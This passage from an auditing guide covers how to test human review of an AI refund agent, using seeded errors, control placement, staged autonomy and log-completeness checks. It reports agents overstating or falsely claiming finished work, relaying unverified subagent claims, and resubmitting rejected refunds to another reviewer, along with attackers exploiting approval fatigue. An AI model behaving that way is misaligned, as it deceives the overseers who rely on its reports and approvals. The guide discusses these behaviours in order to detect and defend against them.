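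*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no increase in misses for rarer targets, even among novices, perhaps because its task was fairly easy. Some misses may also be wrong answers given by accident. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that people who keep giving the same answer can start giving it too quickly. Giving reviewers on a refund team a short period to take back an approval might catch some of these mistakes.

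All of this research concerns finding things in images, while checking a refund means reading and comparing records, so the percentages may not apply to refund reviews. But a reviewer who has approved 300 good refunds in a row has an obvious reason to expect the next one to be good, so an auditor shouldn't assume that refund teams avoid the problem.

Telling people to concentrate doesn't seem to help much. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* says that people have surprisingly little voluntary control over the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that failed in earlier experiments, including making people wait before they answer and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at. It reports that mixing in extra cases with known targets did help.

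In the first experiment in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of the real trials. The students found more of the real Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials that each contained a T and were followed by feedback. False alarms stayed rare, although the paper notes that a similar method had increased them in earlier work.

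In the second experiment, people looked for either a T or an O. When every extra trial contained the same letter, the extra trials helped people find that letter but not the other one. So if a retailer tests its reviewers only with wrong amounts, they may get better at finding wrong amounts but no better at noticing that the customer never returned the coat.

### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

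A seeded error is a deliberately wrong case placed among real ones. Airports have used the method for years under the name threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and the software records whether the screener reports it. The screener then learns that the threat wasn't real. At many airports under EU rules, screeners who fall below a minimum score must take extra training and pass a test before they return to screening.

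The ICO's "options to consider" include something similar: "mystery shopping exercises", in which someone deliberately gives misleading information "if the human disagrees with the AI". This wording could describe two different tests. The auditor could include misleading information in a case and see whether the reviewer disagrees with the AI, which tests whether reviewers notice errors. Or the auditor could wait until the reviewer has disagreed and then give them a misleading reason to change their mind, which tests whether they stand by a refusal. The second test matters if the retailer's agent can answer a rejection with a confident explanation and submit the refund again.

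**Unrealistic seeds** make reviewers look better than they are. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners at a European airport rate 600 projected images from that airport. Screeners there detected 88% of projected threats on average, but the raters judged 34% of the images unrealistic. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, and others sat where no attacker would leave them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The raters judged 65% of images unrealistic when the threat lay among loose items in a tray, but only 8% when it was inside a bag. Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the detection rate probably overstates how well screeners would find real threats. It is more reliable for comparing screeners, since those who do better on projected threats also do better in a separate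 certification test.

Reviewers who recognise the seeds can catch them without checking anything else. A refund seed might be recognisable from a customer account with no history, a round amount, or an order number out of sequence. The auditor should ask an experienced colleague from outside the team to pick the seeds out of a mixed batch of cases. If that person can do so without opening the order records, the seeds need to be made more realistic. Staff may also warn each other once they find one, so it helps to use several kinds of error.

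**Seeds that cause real effects** are the most serious hazard. Anthropic avoided the problem by changing only the text on the screen, so approving the dangerous command ran nothing. A refund seed has to pass through more of the system to look real. If a reviewer approves it, the retailer might pay someone, and if a reviewer rejects it, a real customer might get an email accusing them of a false claim. Blocking the payment after the approval screen may not be enough. At the invented retailer, the blocked payment might go on the "failed" list, and the retry job would then send it at 3 a.m.

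Seeding is also a form of workplace surveillance, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* points out, and managers might use the results to rank staff. If pay depends on the score, reviewers have a reason to look for seeds and neglect the real cases. The retailer should tell reviewers that tests take place but not when, and agree beforehand who will see individual results.

### Running the test on refunds

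For the invented retailer, the auditor would:

1. List the kinds of wrong refund that matter, using the map of control points, past incidents and customer complaints.
2. Copy real past cases and change one fact in each, such as the amount, the item returned or the date of purchase. The customer accounts belong to the auditor but have a believable order history.
3. Have a second person confirm that each refund is wrong, and that the reviewer's screen contains enough information to show it.
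4. Decide what counts as a catch. Rejecting the refund, correcting it and passing it to a supervisor with the right concern all count. A request that times out doesn't.
5. Send a few seeds through the test copy of the deployment, approving some and rejecting others, and check that nothing reaches the payment processor, the retry list or a real customer.
6. Place the seeds at random across reviewers, shifts and busy periods, with the agent's usual confident summary attached.
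7. Afterwards, tell the reviewers which cases were seeds, and remove the seeds from the retailer's refund statistics.

The auditor also has to decide how quickly to add the seeds. Suppose 1% of the agent's real proposals are wrong, which is 20 a month. Adding 50 seeds in one month would raise the number of wrong proposals to 70, and reviewers who see more than three times as many errors as usual may become more alert. Adding ten a month for five months would raise the monthly number only to 30. The slower test better reflects how reviewers normally perform, which is why Evans and colleagues spread their cases over nine months.

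### Reading the result

In the invented case, reviewers catch 30 of the 50 seeded errors, a catch rate of 60%. Another 50 seeds could easily give a different figure, so the auditor also reports a range. A common way to calculate it is the Wilson interval, where p is the measured rate, n the number of seeds, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.6 and n = 50, the formula gives a range of about 46% to 72%. Halving the width of that range would take roughly 200 seeds. The formula treats each seed as an independent trial, so the range is too narrow if one careless reviewer got most of them.

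Reviewers caught 60% of the seeds, which is more than the rota would suggest, since the team has time to read only 40% of the records in full. This is probably because some errors are visible at a glance. Suppose 25 of the seeds had an error that was visible in the agent's summary, and reviewers caught 23 of them. The other 25 looked fine in the summary and were wrong only according to the order record. Reviewers caught 7 of those, or 28%, with a range of about 14% to 48%, so most errors of this kind would be approved.

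The overall catch rate therefore depends on which errors the auditor seeds. If four out of five of the agent's real errors are visible only in the order record, the catch rate for real errors would be nearer 41% (0.8 × 28% + 0.2 × 92%). To estimate the real mix of errors, the auditor can take a random sample of refunds that reviewers approved and another of those they rejected, and decide each case again from the full record. The auditor can also use the first sample to estimate how many wrong refunds the retailer is paying, which is needed to calculate expected loss.

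The sample of rejected refunds also helps show whether reviewers are rejecting valid refunds, since a team that rejected everything would catch every seeded error. Evans and colleagues included 50 healthy mammograms for a similar reason. If the retailer's reviewers respond to the test by refusing any refund that looks slightly unusual, their catch rate will go up, but customers will be denied refunds they are owed.

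## Judging whether the controls are well placed and sufficient

A control can work as designed and still allow too much harm. In the invented refund agent example, the auditor now knows that 150 large refunds a month skip review and that reviewers catch 60% of seeded errors. Whether that is good enough depends on how many refunds are wrong, what each one costs, and what a better control would cost. The auditor also has to judge whether human approval is the right control on each route, since a spending cap would prevent more harm on some of them.

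### Where a control belongs

The severity of a single wrong action determines how much effort a control is worth. If the company can reverse the action, the control can come later. Some actions may be too fast for a person to take part at all. Volume matters because small harms add up and every extra case uses some of the reviewers' attention.

The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) recommends placing human decisions according to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. It cites a Singapore government framework with four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user. The trigger for unusual behaviour would help the retailer because a fixed threshold ignores context. For example, a $150 refund may deserve a person's attention if it is the customer's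 fifth that week.

On the invented retailer's map, these criteria lead to different controls:

- **Card refunds above $200** number about 70 a day, and the retailer can cancel them until 4 a.m. Approval by a person is practical.
- **Store credit** needs no reviewer while the $50 cap holds, provided the retailer also limits how often the agent can use the tool.
- **Emails** can expose a customer's address, nobody can recall them, and the agent sends far too many for anyone to read. A program could check that any address in a message belongs to the person receiving it.

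### Four controls compared

| Control | What speaks for it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | A person can stop any wrong action before it takes effect | Most cases are trivial, so reviewers stop reading, and customers wait |
| Approval above a threshold | Reviewers spend their time on the costliest actions | Losses build up below the threshold |
| Sampled review afterwards | It costs little, and reviewers have time to read | It misses most individual errors and finds the rest late |
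| Automatic limits | They act on every case at the agent's speed | They can't tell a wrong refund from a right one of the same size |

Losses below a threshold can exceed those above it. Suppose the retailer's agent also pays 30,000 smaller refunds a month, averaging $40, and 2% are wrong. Those 600 errors cost $24,000. Reviewers who spent 90 seconds reading each record before approving it would need 750 hours, which would cost $22,500 at $30 an hour. If they caught 60% of the errors, they would save $14,400, less than the cost of the reviews. A program that blocks a second refund for the same item might prevent many of these errors at almost no cost.

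Sampling is much more likely to catch a repeated error than an isolated one. If reviewers read a random 10% of refunds, the chance that their sample includes at least one of k wrong refunds is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, though they still have to notice the error. The chance of inclusion is 10% for a single large fraud and 88% for 20 errors with the same cause, such as a misread returns policy.

Controls can also work together. Bengio and colleagues describe an IBM framework that responds to problems in steps, first slowing the agent's tool calls, then cutting off sensitive resources, and shutting the agent down only in critical cases. The retailer could slow refunds automatically whenever the day's total looked unusual, giving a person time to investigate.

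### Whether approval by people can scale

According to Bengio and colleagues, when agents carry out long, complex sequences of actions, people cannot approve each one. They cite evidence from companies that sell agents. Microsoft told US officials that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers, while Perplexity and Anthropic both named approval fatigue as a central weakness. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit this fatigue by wearing reviewers down or showing them harmless-looking summaries. Some financial supervisors also doubt that human review can keep up.

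Daya, Dunlap and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance*, describe a platform on which people approve an agent's task, plan and result. They argue that once a company can no longer review each item, it needs scheduled replay, which means rerunning a fixed set of cases to see whether the agent's performance has changed. The researchers work for Zafin, which makes the platform. Their study covers 49 software changes there and mostly estimates the effort the platform saved, so it doesn't show whether replay finds the errors that reviewers would have caught.

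Most of these arguments are against requiring people to approve everything, which few defenders of human review propose. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is pessimistic about current practice but proposes giving reviewers' needs the same priority as the agent's capabilities. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) likewise treats oversight as a design problem, that of enabling people to find unwanted behaviour and react to it effectively. Zhu and Cai would judge an arrangement by whether people detect problems, how well and quickly they intervene, how much mental effort this takes, and whether the system recovers.

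For the invented retailer, approval of large refunds can scale. Reading every record in the queue takes 50 hours a month, about a third of one full-time job, and the retailer could schedule that time. Approving all 40,000 requests would take 1,000 hours, or about six full-time jobs. It is harder to know whether consequential actions will stay a small share of the total as companies give agents more to do. Nobody can answer that for all companies, but an auditor can compare the hours needed with the hours scheduled at one company and measure the catch rate.

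Bengio and colleagues report growing support for a compromise called graduated autonomy, in which a company relaxes its approval requirements as the agent proves reliable. The company has to decide how much evidence of reliability to require before relaxing them.

### Choosing how much to review

*READY or Not*, published in September 2026 by researchers at the AI company Scale AI, offers a method for choosing the cheapest review policy that is good enough. It has five steps:

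1. Set a reliability target, which is the share of cases that the agent and its reviewers must get right between them.
2. Run the agent on representative cases with known answers. Record whether it was right and how confident it said it was.
3. On half the cases, find the cheapest policy that reaches the target. In the paper's example, a policy is a confidence threshold. The company accepts answers above it and sends the rest to a person.
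4. Freeze the policy.
5. Test it on the other half. It passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence range reaches the target. Anyone who changes the policy after seeing the results needs new cases for the next test.

Let s be the share of answers accepted without review, a the share of those that are right, and h the share of reviewed cases that end up right. Then:

reliability = s·a + (1 − s)·h

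The researchers tried the method on 16 AI systems and 750 questions about hospital records, such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Sonnet 5 required less review because its stated confidence better predicted which of its answers were wrong.

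For Sonnet 5, the formula gives 70.4% × 83.7% + 29.6% × 90%, or about 85.6%. This is well above 76%, partly because the researchers aimed five points above the target when choosing the policy. Across a range of targets, 95% of policies passed the final test with that margin and only 46% without it. The systems also used only a limited number of confidence levels, so the amount of review could change only in jumps. The researchers acknowledge that this makes a comparison at one target imprecise.

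Two other systems show why the last step matters. GLM-5.2 needed review of only 10.9% of its cases and scored 76.2% on the unseen half, but it failed because the lower end of its range was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed only by sending every case to a person.

The formula assumes that 90% of reviewed cases end up right, but no one reviewed the cases that the policies sent to people. When the researchers assumed 80% instead and chose the policies again, the share of cases needing review rose to 41.6% for Sonnet 5 and 68.8% for GPT-5.4. The original policies would still pass if at least 67.7% of reviewed cases ended up right for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4.

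An auditor can compare these figures with a measured catch rate. Suppose half the cases sent to reviewers are wrong and reviewers never spoil a correct answer. To get 90% of the cases right, they must correct 80% of the errors. At the refund team's catch rate of 60%, they get only 80% right, and the original GPT-5.4 policy narrowly fails. The paper advises anyone who measures reviewers to use the lower end of the measured range. It also warns that reviewers may do worse than expected because the policy is designed to send them the harder cases.

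### How much credit a human check deserves

Engineers who assess chemical plants have long had to quantify human reliability. In layer of protection analysis, they estimate how often a dangerous event will begin, then multiply by the chance that each safeguard fails. If a tank would overfill once in ten years without safeguards, an operator misses the alarm one time in ten, and an automatic shutdown fails one time in a hundred, the accident should happen about once in 10,000 years.

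When engineers count an operator's response to an alarm as a safeguard, they usually assume it will fail at least one time in ten. The alarm must be clear, and the operator must know what to do, have practised it, and have time to finish. The alarm and the response must not depend on the equipment that caused the problem. The company must also test the arrangement and keep records. If an important condition isn't met, the engineers don't count the response as a safeguard.

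If the refund reviewers failed one time in ten, their catch rate would be 90%, far above the 60% that the auditor measured. Their task is harder than responding to an alarm in one respect, because an alarm indicates that something is probably wrong, while nearly every refund in a review queue is fine.

If a company proposes to add a second reviewer, the benefit depends on whether the two reviewers miss errors independently. In the invented test, reviewers caught 92% of the errors visible in the agent's summary and only 28% of the others. With equal numbers of each, one reviewer would miss 40% of all errors. Two reviewers who both rely on the summary would miss less than 1% of the visible errors and about 52% of the hidden ones, or 26% overall. Multiplying the two 40% miss rates gives only 16%, which is too low because both reviewers tend to miss the hidden errors. Putting the order record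 on the first reviewer's screen might catch more errors than hiring the second.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of counting a human response as a safeguard without testing it properly. The aircraft had software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down automatically. Boeing's hazard assessments relied on assumptions about how pilots would recognise and respond to an unintended activation. One of the aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing everyone on board both planes.

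The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined those assumptions while the investigations were still under way. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) found that the crews had not responded as Boeing assumed. They faced several alerts at once, and the combination did not prompt them to carry out the correct procedure immediately. Aerospace America reported that Boeing had not tested how pilots would react to all the possible alerts. US certification guidance allowed such assumptions but gave no clear direction on the effect of multiple alerts, and the NTSB called for better ways of checking the assumptions. The pilots' response was only one factor in the crashes, but the safety case depended on it.

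An auditor could repeat this mistake by testing refund reviewers on a quiet morning, one case at a time. The auditor should credit the retailer only with the catch rate its reviewers achieve with a full queue and the usual interruptions, including in December.

### Reducing review in stages

Utah is trying graduated autonomy in medicine through a pilot, begun in autumn 2026, in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages. For the first 100 patients, a doctor approves every prescription before it goes out. In the next stage, covering 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them daily. After that, a doctor reviews a sample each week.

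The placement makes sense for this drug group. The system can choose only from preapproved treatments applied to the skin, and it doesn't handle severe acne. A doctor who finds a mistake the next day can usually tell the patient to stop. The same schedule would be much riskier for a drug that can do serious harm with the first dose.

The numbers of patients give only moderate assurance. By the zero-failure rule, finding no errors in 100 cases would support an error rate below about 3%, and finding none in 500 would support a rate below about 0.6%. A harmful reaction that affects one patient in 2,000 would have only a 22% chance of appearing among 500 patients.

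These limits also assume that the doctors notice every error. If they caught only 60% of errors, a true error rate of up to 5% would still be plausible after they found none in 100 cases, and up to 1% after they found none in 500.

A perfect record is also unlikely, judging by the company's own figures. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. If they disagreed with 4%, the chance of no disagreements in 100 cases would be under 2%. If they disagreed in four of 100 cases, a true disagreement rate as high as about 9% would be plausible. Some disagreements will be matters of taste, so someone has to decide which ones count as errors and how many errors the system can make and still move to the next stage.

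Another Utah pilot, in which the company Legion uses AI to renew psychiatric prescriptions, has explicit pass marks. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with more than 98% of the first 250 decisions, which they review in advance, and with more than 99% of the next 1,000, which they review afterwards. Monthly random samples follow. The first mark allows at most four disagreements, but a system with a true disagreement rate of 3% would pass it about one time in eight, so the larger second stage is an important check.

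Staged review has critics in the medical profession. In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic used AI to renew common prescriptions. Officials refused, explaining in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a doctor was still approving every renewal. This is a good answer for the first stage, but it doesn't show that later stages will be safe. For those stages, officials rely on evidence from the earlier ones, monthly reports, and the power to change or cancel the pilot.

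A retailer could copy this approach, with pass marks set in advance and a rule for returning to full approval if results get worse. The retailer should also start again for each new kind of refund. In the Doctronic pilot, doctors similarly review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

### Calculating what remains

Residual risk is the expected harm that remains with the controls working as measured. For large refunds at the invented retailer, the auditor needs the number of refunds that reviewers see (N), the number that bypass them (B), the share that are wrong (e), the catch rate (c) and the average loss (L):

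monthly loss = L × e × [N × (1 − c) + B]

Suppose that re-deciding a sample of real cases shows that 2% of the agent's proposals are wrong, not the 1% assumed for the seeded test. Then 40 of the 2,000 refunds in the queue are wrong, and reviewers miss 16 of them. The retry job pays another three wrong refunds. At $400 each, these 19 refunds cost $7,600 a month.

| Option | Wrong refunds missed by reviewers | Wrong refunds paid without review | Monthly loss |
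|---|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | 16 | 3 | $7,600 |
| Send the retry job's refunds to reviewers | 17.2 | 0 | $6,880 |
| Raise the catch rate to 90% | 4 | 3 | $2,800 |
| Do both | 4.3 | 0 | $1,720 |

Raising the catch rate saves $4,800 a month, compared with $720 for closing the bypass, but it also costs more. Reading all 2,150 records would take about 54 hours instead of the 20 now scheduled, adding roughly $1,000 a month at $30 an hour. The savings would justify that expense if the catch rate rose to 90%, but the extra time may not be enough. The auditor would have to seed errors again to find out. A safety engineer wouldn't usually assume a catch rate much above 90%, so the retailer shouldn't plan on one.

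The retailer should still close the bypass first, because its claim about approval is false until the bypass is closed. Losses on a single night could also far exceed the average. If the approval screen failed during a fraud attack, the retry job could pay 500 false claims by morning, costing the retailer $200,000. The job normally sends about five large refunds a night, worth $2,000 in total, so a nightly cap of $5,000 would limit the loss while engineers close the bypass.

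READY has an optional test for rare, large losses like this. For example, a company can set a limit on the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. But only about four of 375 test cases would fall in that group, and READY says a company with too few such cases should report insufficient evidence. A cap is therefore more dependable for the refund agent than an estimate of these losses.

The $7,600 estimate is uncertain. The catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%, which puts the loss between about $5,700 and $9,800 even if the 2% is exact. If most real errors are visible only in the order record, the catch rate is nearer 41% and the loss is almost $11,000. The auditor can check the estimate against the sample of approved refunds. If reviewers miss 16 errors a month, about 0.8% of approved refunds should be wrong. A much higher share would suggest the seeded errors were too easy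 to catch. The sample would need at least several hundred refunds to be useful, because 300 would contain only two or three errors on average.

The calculation also leaves out customers whose valid refunds the reviewers reject. If stricter reviewing led the team to refuse 1% of the 1,960 correct refunds in the queue, about 20 customers a month would lose money the retailer owes them. The auditor should report these refusals separately and set a limit for them too.

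## Writing the conclusion and deciding when it lapses

Most people who rely on an audit never see the logs or test results. They read a few pages, perhaps months later, and some read only the conclusion. The auditor therefore has to limit the conclusion to what the evidence supports and say when readers should stop relying on it.

### Restating the claim so that records can settle it

"A person approves every refund above $200" names no period, doesn't say whether store credit counts, and leaves open what would prove an approval. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable only if it specifies four things in advance: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For the invented retailer, the restated claim might be:

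> From 1 June to 31 October 2026, a reviewer approved every card refund above $200 before the 4 a.m. batch, and the processor paid the approved amount to the approved customer.

The auditor would check it against the retailer's approval log and the processor's payment log. Zhao allows three verdicts:

- **Contradicted.** The records show at least one refund that broke the policy. If the fault is a missing approval, the approval log must be complete for the relevant time.
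- **Supported.** The evidence shows that the records include every refund, and each refund has a valid approval.
- **Undecidable.** The surviving records can't settle the question, and the auditor names the missing one.

Suppose the retailer loses one night's approval log in a server move. Payments from that night with no approval on record are undecidable, because a reviewer may have approved them. The auditor reports the lost log separately as a record-keeping failure.

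One exception disproves a claim about "every" refund, but it wouldn't by itself make the control ineffective. The auditor can report that the claim is false and also state the share of cases in which the control worked. Zhao doesn't cover sampling and illustrates the method only with constructed records, so the method can't replace the seeded test of the reviewers.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

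The main international standard for audits of anything other than past financial results is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). The IAASB writes mainly for accountants, but other auditors can use the standard if they follow equally demanding rules on ethics and quality control. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* argues that the standard already suits AI systems. BABL AI is an AI-auditing firm and has an interest in that conclusion, but one of the standard's own examples is a statement that a company's internal control operated effectively during a period.

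The standard has two levels of assurance. For **reasonable assurance**, the auditor does enough work to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, and then states positively that the claim is correct in all material respects. For **limited assurance**, the auditor does less work and accepts a higher risk. The auditor then states only whether anything came to their attention to suggest that the claim is materially wrong, and must warn in the report that this level of assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

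Limited assurance could easily mislead readers about refunds. An auditor who interviewed the operations manager and read 25 cases from the approval screen could truthfully write that nothing suggested a problem, even though the retry job was paying 150 large refunds a month without review.

Neither level of assurance is a percentage. A report shouldn't offer "95% assurance", because a 95% confidence range describes only the uncertainty in one sample, not whether the auditor missed a payment route.

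When the auditor can't give a clean conclusion, IAASB provides three alternatives. In a qualified conclusion, the auditor accepts the claim "except for" a stated problem. In an adverse conclusion, the auditor rejects the claim because the problems are both material and pervasive. In a disclaimer, the auditor gives no conclusion for lack of evidence. If the retry job were the retailer's only problem, a qualified conclusion might be enough, since the job is a single route. But the reviewers' low catch rate affects all the other large refunds, so an adverse conclusion fits better.

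The standard also allows separate conclusions on different aspects of a subject. The auditor can therefore report on each of the five claims separately, so that readers don't overlook the people operating a gate because the gate itself is well built.

### Design on a date and operation over a period

The report should give one conclusion on the design of the controls as of a stated date, and another on their operating effectiveness over a stated period. Many service companies already commission reports that cover both. For example, Infinite Open Source Solutions' *System and Organization Controls (SOC) 2 Type 2 Report on Management's Description* (2026) covers the design and operating effectiveness of a software company's controls from 1 December 2024 to 1 December 2025.

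The retailer can't assume that a supplier's report of this kind covers agents. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that standard SOC 1 reports, which concern controls relevant to customers' financial reporting, may not address the risks of agents that vendors build into their software.

If the retailer replaced its approval screen on 1 September, the auditor would need to test both versions or limit the conclusion to one of them. A design can be flawed even if the record for the period is clean. If the approval screen never went down between June and October, the retry job might have sent no large refunds, but it could still have sent them without approval if the screen had failed.

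### Execution records and displayed reasoning

Besides the basic contents of an execution record, AIUC asks for retrieved documents, the parameters and results of each tool call, and the outcome at each gate. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a single missing field can make a rule impossible to check. If the log shows that the agent called the payment tool but omits the amount, nobody can tell whether the $200 rule applied.

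Retries need recording too. Suppose a reviewer rejects a $450 refund, and the agent resubmits it as $430 to a second reviewer, who approves it. A log that kept only the last attempt would make this look like an ordinary approval.

Many models also display a running account of their reasoning. In its response to the FSB's consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), AIUC notes that the report suggests in several places logging this reasoning, but says in an annex that it may not reflect the steps the model actually took. For example, a refund agent might write "I checked the order record" without having opened it. The execution record, however, would show whether the agent called the lookup tool. AIUC adds that storing the reasoning can create privacy and legal problems.

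*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists reasoning traces among the things developers should log, including plans the agent rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. A tool log can't supply these. If the agent wrote that the approval screen had timed out and that it would "try another way", the auditor would know where to look next. The retailer therefore has good reason to keep these traces, with suitable privacy limits, but the auditor should treat them as leads and confirm them from other records.

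Agents' final reports need the same caution. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes an agent that submitted a product return, received a forged success message, and declared the task finished without checking the order's status. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3% of the unfaithful claims overstated what the agent had accomplished. One agent reported "Done" after putting its changes on a different branch from the one the request was tracking.

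Agents can also pass on each other's mistakes. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites Anthropic's acknowledgement that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". When the retailer's main agent tells a reviewer that a refund "passed the fraud check", the auditor should look for the fraud-checking agent's own result.

Independent checks seem to greatly reduce false reports of success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) puts the rate of such reports at 3% in the parts of one benchmark where an independent process could verify the agent's actions, compared with 44–52% where none could. The tasks may also have differed in other ways, so the check may not explain the whole gap.

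### Checking that the log is complete

A log can mislead by omission even when every entry in it is true. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, found this in SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents. When the model sent several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent refused the reply, asked for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the refusal. It dropped replies for this or one other reason in 19 of 28 runs, leaving no sign of it in the records.

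Companies often protect logs with a hash chain, in which each entry contains a code calculated from the one before, so later changes can be detected. A hash chain doesn't detect an entry that was false when the software wrote it. Dai and colleagues made a harness leave out the model's reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 others, and the hash chain verified all 28 records. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

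Careful reading didn't help much either. In a separate test, panels of three people flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of clean ones as altered.

A second log of the messages between the harness and the model, written outside the harness, did work. By comparing the two logs in both directions, Dai and colleagues found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. They tested coding tasks and made the alterations themselves, so the figures may not carry over to refunds. But none of the 16 agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework, so an auditor will probably need a second source.

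For payments, the auditor checks the log against the processor's ledger. The auditor has already matched each payment to a route to check the map. A payment without a logged approval may point to a gap in the map, but it may also mean that the log lost an entry. The auditor then matches each logged refund to a payment in the ledger. If there is no payment, the refund may have failed before it went through, or the log may contain an entry for a refund that never happened.

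The ledger can't show whether the log includes every refusal, because a refused refund produces no payment. The auditor can instead compare the log with the refund requests in the company's email and chat systems. If customers sent 40,000 requests in a month and the agent's log holds decisions on 39,400, the other 600 requests may never have been answered.

Where no second record exists, numbering the entries can help auditors detect deletions. *HANSARD* (2026) proposes a design for recording what agents do, in which a separate program numbers every entry on each channel so that a deleted entry leaves a gap. Numbering can't reveal actions on a channel that nobody monitors.

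### Agents that work on exported data

An agent may also do its work on a copy of the data, outside the system that keeps the audit trail. *NetSuite, AI agents and the new audit assurance gap* (Anthony, 2026) reports the concerns of Josh Robinson, head of internal audit at the space-station company Vast Space. Robinson said that auditors used to be able to read people's judgments in handwritten notes, emails or chat messages, and that agents have removed these traces. The analyst firm IDC (2026) likewise writes that there is often no record of what an agent did. Neither source measures how often this happens at ordinary companies.

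Suppose the retailer exports a month of refund requests to a spreadsheet, an agent marks 300 of them "approve", and an employee uploads the result. The accounting system logs the export and the upload, but not what the agent did in between. It attaches the employee's name to all 300 refunds, so a person appears to have decided each one.

Robinson recommends testing completeness and accuracy at every step. For the spreadsheet, the auditor would compare the number of requests and their total value before and after, then trace individual refunds back to the original orders. These checks can show that no request disappeared and no amount changed, but not whether anyone reviewed the agent's choices. Unless the employee recorded a decision on each refund, the auditor should treat the 300 approvals as unproven. The retailer could prevent the problem by having the accounting system reject any uploaded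 refund above $200 until a reviewer approves it there.

### What the report contains

The following list combines the requirements of IAASB and AIUC with the results of the earlier tests.

| Part of the report | What it states |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Each version of the model, prompts, tools, permissions and thresholds that ran in the period |
| Criteria | The policy, and the pass marks that the auditor set before testing |
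| Map | Every route to a consequential action, including unused bypass routes |
| Tests and samples | What the auditor tested, how many cases, how the auditor chose them, and the margin of error |
| Failures | Each failure, its cause, and any repair and retest |
| Not examined | Exclusions, refused access and undecidable cases |
| Residual risk | The expected harm, its range, and the assumptions behind it |
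| Conditions | What the company must change, and by when |
| Accountable owner | The person at the company who answers for keeping the agent running |
| Status and expiry | Whether the agent is approved, restricted or suspended, and what would reopen the conclusion |

The company, not the auditor, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The IAASB requires a warning if the criteria serve a special purpose, such as estimating an insurer's losses.

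An auditor who brings in an outside specialist on agents remains fully responsible for the conclusion. The IAASB (2026) amendments on using external experts apply to assurance work that begins on or after 15 December 2026.

### A sample finding

In the invented refund case, the main finding might read as follows.

> The claim that a person approves every refund above $200 is false, so the audit conclusion is adverse. The auditor examined card refunds from 1 June to 31 October 2026. The processor paid 10,750 card refunds above $200 in that period, an average of 2,150 a month. The approval log, which is complete for the period, contains a matching approval for 10,000 of them, or 2,000 a month. A night-time retry job sent the other 750, and nobody reviewed them. Reviewers caught 30 of 50 seeded errors (60%, with a 95% range of 46% to 72%), below the pass mark of 80%. They caught 23 of the 25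 errors visible in the agent's summary, but only 7 of the 25 visible only in the order record. The retailer pays an estimated 19 wrong large refunds a month, at a cost of about $7,600, though the loss could be almost $11,000 if most real errors are visible only in the order record. The audit did not cover December volumes or the model provider's internal systems. Its conditions require capping the retry job at $5,000 a night immediately, sending the job's refunds to reviewers by 31 December, scheduling enough time to read every record, and then repeating the seeded test. The finance director is responsible for these conditions. Readers should not rely on this finding after 28 February 2027, or after any change listed in the report.

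The retailer could truthfully tell customers that a person reviews about 93% of refunds above $200 and that reviewers caught about 60% of the errors in a test. If mistakes are equally common in reviewed and unreviewed refunds, the retailer stops about 24 of the 43 wrong large refunds that its agent proposes each month, or 56%. A customer or insurer who read the original claim would probably have expected it to stop far more.

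### Changes that reopen the conclusion

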